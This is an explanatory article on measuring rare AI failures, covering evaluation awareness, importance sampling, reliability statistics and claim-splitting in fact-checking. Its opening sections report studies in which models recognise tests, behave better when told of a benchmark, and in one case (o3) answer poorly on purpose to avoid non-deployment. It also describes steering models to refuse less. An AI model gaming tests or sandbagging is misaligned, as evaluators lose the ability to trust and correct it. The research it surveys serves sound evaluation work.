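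### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues, who developed deployment simulation, the method that has a new model continue old conversations, also measured how recognisable the simulated conversations were as tests. They collected GPT-5.2's responses in real use, in the simulation and in six traditional tests, and applied three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, as a third measure, for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the response.

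| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

(Scheming means secretly pursuing an aim against instructions, and reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.)

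The first column is close to the worked example. The classifier recognised nearly all traditional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the conversations the classifier mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

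Other tests are harder to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and agent sessions, 413 of them from tests, and asked several questions about where each came from. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest version did best in each of the three commercial model families.

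These results come from models that were asked to look for a test. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. Models mention tests much less often when they are not asked to look for them. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found statements about alignment tests in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or wrote about them less often. A later Forkast report gave a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

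Researchers have therefore examined the models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple calculation on this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in six open-weight models, scoring above 0.7 for each model on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. The internal signal for a given prompt hardly predicted what the model wrote in response.

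Such signals may not show recognition. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that the usual internal measurements respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. If a chatbot is more careful with questions in this layout, the company's claimed failure rate is misleading whether or not the chatbot has recognised a test. But if it is reacting only to the layout, rewriting the questions might be enough to fix the problem.

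### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise every test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming reasoning from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Testing for oversight gaming requires an experiment that changes what the model believes about its situation but keeps the task the same.

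In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds, an evaluator who happened to mention a benchmark in the instructions would measure about a fifth of the rate for Fable 5.2 on this task that another evaluator would measure without mentioning one.

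Test awareness can also make a system look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, though some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the situations were not identical. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real situations was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

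A model can also misbehave more in a test for other reasons. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when the requests seem to have no real consequences. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores highly on a set of questions. Metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% of samples in the late stage of capability training to 54.5% in the released model, and deliberately poor answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

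Earlier experiments had found an effect in the more worrying direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert misbehaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. An evaluator therefore can't correct a measured failure rate by a standard factor, and may not know whether the rate is too high or too low without an experiment on that model.

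Published safety reports do not always fill this gap. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural tests. It found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

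Training a model not to mention tests would remove one sign that it recognises them, but the model might still behave differently when tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. They then altered the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still showed the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya face the same uncertainty about o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the test, and the researchers are still working on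 a way to tell which.

### What an unrecognisable test restores

If the chatbot receives exactly the same kind of input in the test as in use, its failure rate must be the same in both, even if someone built it to cheat. Its response can depend only on its input and on chance, so it cannot behave well just for the test.

A similar argument applies when the chatbot can barely distinguish tests from real use. Take the best possible detector that sees everything the chatbot sees, and let *d* be the share of tests that it labels as tests minus the share of real cases that it labels as tests. The chatbot's failures also depend only on what it sees, so one could build a detector from them, for instance by labelling a case as real whenever the chatbot fails. No detector does better than the best one, so the failure rates in the test and in use differ by at most *d*.

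In OpenAI's comparison, the classifier labelled 5.12% of simulated and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, a difference of 0.26 percentage points. A better detector might find a larger difference, so *d* is probably at least that big. A *d* of 0.26 points would matter little for a misbehaviour that occurs in 5% of conversations, but if the claim is that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the true rate could be several times that limit. It would be that high only if the chatbot exploited the difference fully, which the recognition rates alone don't rule out.

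Small traces are also hard to remove. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations with Claude to be more natural than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove this difference, because the earlier messages kept their style. An evaluator who tests one company's model on another company's conversations may therefore leave a clue in every test case. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tests, such as competition problems or invented emergencies, may have no real counterpart.

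Even a perfectly disguised test covers only the conditions under which it runs. A system that behaves well until some date after its release, and badly from then on, could pass every test before the release without recognising any of them as tests. The evaluator can change the date the system sees, but can't supply next year's news. A failure might also depend on an unusual input missing from the sample, and a person who knows that input could trigger the failure as often as they like after the release. Or it might depend on a situation that has not yet occurred, such as access to a tool that no earlier model had.

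To catch such failures, the company has to keep reviewing a random sample of real conversations after the release. It doesn't have to make these look real, because customers are actually using the chatbot. But some customers will meet a new failure before the reviewer does, and the sample can still mislead if the chatbot can tell which conversations someone will review.

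## Can sampling show that a failure is extremely rare?

Some failures do so much harm that an upper limit of even 0.1% on their rate is useless. Designers of civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. A system with a failure rate of λ per hour runs for *t* hours without a failure with probability e^(−λ*t*), so the rule of three works for hours as well as for cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would have to run for about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies for 340 years. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot measure the reliability of software at this level.

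Engineers can reach such rates on paper by combining less reliable parts. If two separately written programs each fail independently once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing one program to the 32,000-hour standard takes 96,000 hours, or about a year with eleven copies. But the only direct way to check independence is to measure how often both programs fail together, which again takes billions of hours. Butler and Finelli raised this objection. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against independence in 1986, when they ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

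Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a system is to keep running without a failure, given how long it has already done so. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure will run for another *s* hours without one with probability *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without a failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is therefore only 50%.

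### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

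Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. They drove about 31 million of those miles from July to September, so even if that rate doesn't increase, the total would reach 275 million around the end of 2026.

Two people died in crashes involving a Waymo during those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. Counting both deaths, the upper limit is about 5 per 100 million miles. Counting only deaths caused by the Waymo, of which there were none, the limit is 2.4, but the figure for human drivers must then leave out the deaths they did not cause. The calculation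 also treats all the miles as tests of one system, although Waymo changed its software during that time. City streets also have a different fatality rate from the country as a whole, which affects the comparison with human drivers.

### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

A clean result can also be judged by how well it distinguishes two particular failure rates. Let *p*₁ be a rate that would be unacceptable and *p*₀ one that would be acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance of passing *n* independent cases at the first rate, divided by the chance at the second:

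[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that the system is unacceptable by this number. Kaur gives the example of 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with the higher rate passes all 520 with probability 59.4%, and one with the lower rate does so with probability 77.1%, so the ratio is 0.77. After seeing 520 passes, someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 43.5%.

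One harmful answer among the 520 would be stronger evidence than a clean result, multiplying the odds by 1.54 and raising that probability to 61%. At higher rates, a clean result is the stronger evidence. If the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the worse one from 50% to 7%. One failure also lowers it, from 50% to 13%, because we would expect about five failures from a model with a rate of 1%.

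The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. In another of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then approve the model only if the test divides the odds that it is unsafe by at least 100. To meet that standard, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from half that rate takes 915 prompts with no failures. For 0.1% it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% it takes 92,097.

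### Adding what engineers already know

When a feasible test changes the odds so little, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the design, the development process or the record of similar products. A full Bayesian calculation would require a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers rarely have grounds to give. From 2011 onwards, Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial statement of belief and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

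Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any road test, that their car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. They say nothing about the other 10%. The evaluator wants a high probability that the car is no worse than human drivers. In the worst case, the 90% lies exactly at *h*/10, and the other 10% lies just above *h*, where an unacceptable car is most likely to get through the test. After *t* miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

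(0.9/0.1) × e^(−0.1*ht*)/e^(−*ht*) = 9 × e^(0.9*ht*).

A probability of 95% means odds of 19, which takes ln(19/9)/(0.9*h*), or 76 million miles. The answer depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence:

| Initial probability that the rate is at most *h*/10 | Miles without a death for a 95% probability that it is at most *h* |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
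| 10% | 524 million |

One objection is that the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. Engineers who start at 95% need no road test at all, and the method is conservative only about what they didn't specify. If their 90% was too optimistic, the result may be too. For extremely rare failures, the test adds almost nothing. Suppose the makers of an aircraft system are 90% sure that it has no faults, and want to show a failure rate below one per billion hours. In the worst case, a million hours without a failure raises the probability from 90% to 90.01%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that anyone who believes in such a low rate after a feasible test must have almost believed it beforehand.

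The method is more useful for claims about a limited period. With the same 90% belief that the system has no faults, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has at least a 97.4% chance of running for another *t*, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults. Without that belief, the chance was 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo studied predictions of this kind in 2013. Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to driverless cars in 2020 and found that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. For a system trained on data, such as a chatbot, it is hard to find evidence that would justify the 90%.

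### Testing likely failures more often

An evaluator who has some idea where the failures are can test those cases more often and correct for it afterwards. As before, let *P* be the mix of cases in real use and *Q* the mix used for testing. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on case *x* and 0 if not. The failure rate under *P* is

Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

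The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from *Q*, with each failure weighted by *P*/*Q*, a method called *importance sampling*. A failure that is fifty times as likely under *Q* as under *P* counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 100 of the 100,000 logged questions, a rate of 0.1%, and all 100 are among the 1,000 questions that mention cleaning products. A simple random sample of 1,000 questions contains one dangerous answer on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. The company instead draws 1,000 questions, each equally likely to come from the cleaning questions or from the rest. A given cleaning question has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each draw instead of 1 in 100,000, so its weight, the ratio of the original chance to the new one, is 0.02. The reviewer finds about 50 dangerous answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000,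 or 0.1%. Its standard deviation is 0.014 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 53,000 questions to be as precise.

Now suppose there are another 400 dangerous answers, to questions about medicines, which nobody suspects. The true rate is then 0.5%. If the company tests only cleaning questions, the estimate stays at 0.1% however many it tests, because *Q* never selects medicine questions. The formula works only if *Q* can produce every failure that *P* can.

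Giving the other questions a tiny chance of being drawn satisfies this condition but hardly helps. If they make up 1% of the draws, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and in 96% of samples none of them gets a dangerous answer. The company then reports about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.12%. In the remaining 4% of samples, a single such failure has a weight of 99 and pushes the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average the correct 0.5%, but almost none comes close to it, much as in Basu's elephant example.

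With half the draws going to the other questions, about two of these failures would turn up and reveal the problem. If none did, 500 clean answers would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6% among those questions. Showing that the rate for the whole log is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 clean answers from questions outside the suspected group. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of samples needed to measure known kinds of failure much more than the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

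In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) used a neural network's own signals to choose *Q*. One of their rules makes the chance of selecting an image proportional to one minus the network's confidence. They compared five new sampling methods with three existing ones on image tasks, and the new ones did better in almost all settings. The gain depends on how well the signal predicts failure. Under the confidence rule, an image misclassified with 99.9% confidence is a hundred times less likely to be selected than one misclassified with 90% confidence, and its weight is a hundred times as large.

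### Sampling from a less safe model

For a language model, an evaluator can also make failures more common by changing the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model responds harmfully when sent the same request many times. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

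To avoid generating so many responses, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that made it less likely to refuse. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model they sampled from. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they also mixed the two models or switched back to the original after the first few words. The results matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

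The comparison reveals little about rates below that. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary responses used as the reference contain one harmful response on average, and none 37% of the time. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

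### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling, which needs examples of the failure, with methods that don't. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of random text. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the event.

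The two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that favour the chosen token. The main alternative recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 recordings into over four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

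Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative because a search for examples can fail completely. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can recover the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

In a later study of the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that such failures are common. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The method based on recombined activity tended to overestimate,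 most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the rare event into steps. If one case in ten gets part of the way to the failure, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the probability of failure is one in a million, though no single step is rare. The method keeps the cases that get furthest, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. It works on the model's internal activity, so some of the cases it creates may not correspond to any real text. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined activity but more scattered, and which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. For a safety claim, an estimate that is ten times too high is usually a smaller problem than an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits.

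Even the reference values are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion trials, so the standard error of its measured rate is nearly half the rate itself.

### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a test of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. For each request in the test, they measured the probability that the model gives the harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests, and they assumed that each tenfold increase in requests divides its logarithm by a constant. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the constant is 2, so the highest should be 10⁻² among 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.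 They fitted the curve this assumption gives to the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, written by another model. It forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce a harmful response. Most experiments counted only one specific sentence as the harmful response, because its probability can be calculated without sampling. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled responses and counted any containing a key word, the average error was only a factor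 of about 1.5.

These forecasts extend to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend further but could not check it at that scale. They also drew the test requests and later requests from the same source, so their results do not cover people who change their requests after seeing the model's answers.

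A curve that fits the observed range can be badly wrong beyond it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines a related forecast, the share of prompts on which a model will succeed, or misbehave, at least once in *k* attempts. The usual method fits a straight line on logarithmic scales. Suppose a model succeeds quickly on most prompts and very slowly on a few, so that the share of prompts without a success after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. A straight line through the values for one and ten attempts predicts that this share will be 0.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5.1%. The paper gets better predictions by using the beta-binomial model described earlier to estimate how the success probability varies between prompts. That model also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the lowest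 probabilities, and a small test provides the least information about those.

Another approach extrapolates from a less safe model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a copy altered so that it rarely refuses. They measured how often the blends complied with a harmful request, starting with blends that complied often. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rates followed a roughly straight line, which they extended to the original model.

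Among requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, the method predicted which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. However, the score only measures how well a method ranks requests, so a method could score well even if all its estimated rates were ten times too low. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew directly from the altered copy, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they observed the straight line in one pair of models and that it may not hold elsewhere.

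### A certain lower limit

Nazeri and colleagues avoid both extrapolation and sampling error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their program searches the tree of possible responses to one prompt, following branches that look likely to lead to harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The model's probability of giving a harmful response to that prompt must be at least this total, because each response is counted only once.

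In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named certain chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, giving an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least about 4 in 10 million for the same prompt and settings. This is enough to disprove a claim that the model never gives a harmful response.

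The search does not show that harmful responses are rare, because the program may have missed far more probable ones. The true rate could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to about 5.2%, which is more than 100,000 times higher. A longer search can only raise the lower limit.

In principle, the same tree could give an upper limit, by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from one. But if each token in a 128-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. A million such harmless responses would have a total probability of less than one in a million, so the upper limit would still be almost 100%. For long responses, the useful upper limits in these experiments still came from ordinary random sampling.

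## Why are behaviours and consequences harder to sample at random than items?

The company can draw 300 questions from its log and claim that at most 1% of the logged questions get a wrong answer. If it also wants to claim that its chatbot is honest, the reviewer has to work out what an honest chatbot would do and check whether this one does it. For example, an honest chatbot would admit a mistake when a customer points one out, and would say that it can't see an order instead of inventing a delivery date. These expected behaviours are *consequences* of the claim. The formulas for random samples would apply only if the consequences could be drawn at random, and nobody has a list of them to draw from.

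### Counting cases and judging predictions

Peirce ranked three kinds of induction in a 1903 lecture, transcribed in FromThePage's *MS 473-474 (1903)*. The weakest, which he nicknamed the pooh-pooh argument, concludes that something does not exist because the reasoner has no evidence of it. A company that calls its chatbot honest because nobody has caught it lying is reasoning this way. A single case can refute such a conclusion. In drafts of a later article, transcribed in FromThePage's *MS 841 (1908)*, Peirce cites scientists who were sure that no stones fall from the sky, until they were proved wrong at the end of the eighteenth century.

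The strongest kind is *quantitative induction*. As Peirce describes it in a draft on FromThePage, the investigator takes a fair sample of a class, finds what share of it has a characteristic chosen in advance, and infers that the same share of the whole class has it. The company's claim about its log is an example.

Between the two is *qualitative induction*, in which the investigator deduces predictions from a hypothesis and tests them. One of Peirce's examples, also on FromThePage, is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who noticed that the speed of light equals a constant from the study of electricity and proposed that light is an electromagnetic oscillation. The hypothesis predicted radio waves, and later also that light exerts pressure. Both predictions came true, but "two out of two" is a poor summary of the evidence, because the discovery of radio waves is much stronger evidence than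 another routine measurement would be. The investigator therefore has to judge how much weight to give each result, whereas quantitative induction uses what Peirce, in a draft on FromThePage, calls "numerable instances of equal evidential values".

Tests of honesty also differ in how much evidence they provide. Suppose the chatbot admits that it misspelt a street name. It also admits that the company lost a parcel, although its instructions tell it to protect the company's reputation. Assume that a dishonest chatbot would pass the first test 95% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and that an honest one would always pass both. Then the first result divides the odds that the chatbot is dishonest by about 1.05, and the second divides them by 5. The 95% and the 20% are guesses, because nobody has measured them on a population of dishonest chatbots.

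The value of a test result also depends on how closely a system's behaviours are correlated. Peirce remarked in 1903 that one man's views are all extreme, whatever they are, while another's opinions form "a strange mosaic". If a chatbot's honesty similarly varies from topic to topic, its honesty about deliveries is little help in predicting what it will say about refunds.

Peirce came to this distinction late. *A Note on Charles Peirce's Theory of Induction* finds it only in texts from 1901 onwards. In FromThePage's *MS 475-476 (1903)*, the lecture that followed, Peirce says he had earlier used "induction" only for the strongest kind and had called the testing of predictions "hypothesis".

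### No list to draw from

Peirce defined random selection by how often each object would come up in the long run. He added in 1903, according to the transcription on FromThePage, that this is "obviously possible only in the case of an enumerable collection", meaning a finite one. He thought induction from a random selection was far more certain than any other.

An evaluator can't give infinitely many consequences the same chance of selection, because the chances would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. The evaluator could still draw from an endless list with unequal chances, such as 1/2 for the first entry, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. This would be a probability sample, but nearly 97% of the draws would come from the first five entries, so the result would depend on how someone had ordered the list.

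The consequences of honesty don't even form an endless list, because no rule produces the next one. The digits of π do form such a list, since anyone can calculate the next digit. Peirce used them to illustrate another form of statistical induction. He expected about 35 fives among the first 350 digits and counted 33.

Almost all the messages a chatbot could receive are gibberish, so a uniform random sample of them would reveal little about how it treats customers. A program could easily draw such a sample, because a maximum message length makes the number of possible messages finite. With 100,000 possible tokens and a maximum of 1,000 tokens per message, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages. A chatbot that answered all the gibberish by asking the customer to rephrase would pass the test even if it lied to every customer.

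### One answer, ten claims or forty

Even when an evaluator has an answer to examine, the number of cases in it may be unclear. *FActScore*, a measure that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split a text into small claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The score depends on how the text is split. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates different ways of splitting with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, but not a food critic. The sentence scores 0% if it is split into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", because both claims are false. It scores 50% if it is split into four claims, that Babbage was French, a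 mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic, because two of them are true.

To measure how much this matters, Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models, and split the same texts in different ways:

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from WiCE, another fact-checking project | 20.2 | 33.0% |
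| Language model with a grammatical analysis of each sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own instructions | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Instructions from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt, which applies grammatical rules | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Examples based on Bertrand Russell's philosophy | 43.5 | 33.0% |

The last method splits a sentence until each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. It produces more than twice as many claims as the first, yet their average scores are equal. PredPatt's low score comes at least partly from bad splitting, since only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. For example, PredPatt turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. The choice of splitting method therefore seems to have only a small effect on the average, as long as the method stays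 faithful to the text.

The choice of method can have a larger effect on comparisons. GPT-4 came third of the 12 models with PredPatt, but first with every other method. Even among the more faithful methods, the ranking of close pairs varied. Alpaca 7B scored 35.0% and Vicuna 7B 32.4% with the Russellian method, but with the coarsest method Alpaca scored 33.7% and Vicuna 34.0%.

A model can also raise its score by making more claims that are easy to get right. *Core (2024)* points out that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. Repetition seems to matter less in ordinary texts. When *DnDScore (2024)* removed duplicate claims, scores changed by at most two percentage points for most splitting methods and by almost four points for one method. *All Claims Are Equal, but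 Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others (2025)* proposes giving important claims more weight, which again requires the judgement that Peirce thought quantitative induction could do without.

The model that splits the text may also correct an error by accident. *DecMetrics (2025)* warns that if a text gives the wrong date of birth for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the model writes the right one, the text gets credit for a fact it did not contain.

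Researchers have not found one correct size for a claim. Very small claims are easier to check but lose their context. For example, nobody can check "She won the prize" without knowing who "she" is and which prize she won. *The Warrant Gap (2026)* concludes that neither very small nor very large claims are ideal. *CREDENCE (2026)* cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that the best size depends on which system checks the claims.

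Finer splitting also makes a sample look larger than it is. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 biographies, and the correlation between claims in the same biography is 0.2. By the design-effect formula, 10 claims per biography are worth about 1,800 independent claims in total, and 40 per biography are worth about 2,300, so quadrupling the number of claims increases the effective sample size by only 27%. *It's All Training (2026)* avoids this mistake. It draws 500 subjects from a list of 52,183 Wikipedia articles, asks a model about each one, and calculates the uncertainty by redrawing whole subjects instead of single claims. The evaluator can sample subjects at random because they are on a list, even though no list of the claims exists.

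Claim-splitting also misses anything an answer leaves out, because an omission produces no claim to check. Leaving things out is a common way to mislead. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a medical evaluation by Williams and others, in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department visits. The summaries invented something in 42% of cases, which claim-splitting can reveal, but they also omitted something clinically relevant in 47%.

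Other behaviour is harder still to divide into units. If the chatbot invents a delivery date and repeats it in nine later messages, an evaluator could count one lie or ten. If it spends an hour arranging a replacement for a parcel that it knows has arrived, the evaluator could count one deception, a dozen misleading actions, or a single dishonest conversation. All of these counts can be correct, but they give different failure rates, so a tolerance of 1% means something different for each.

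### More than one way to choose at random

A list and a unit are still not enough if the cases vary continuously, because "at random" may then describe several procedures. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random *chord*, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle. Three reasonable procedures give three answers:

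| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | The second point falls in the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
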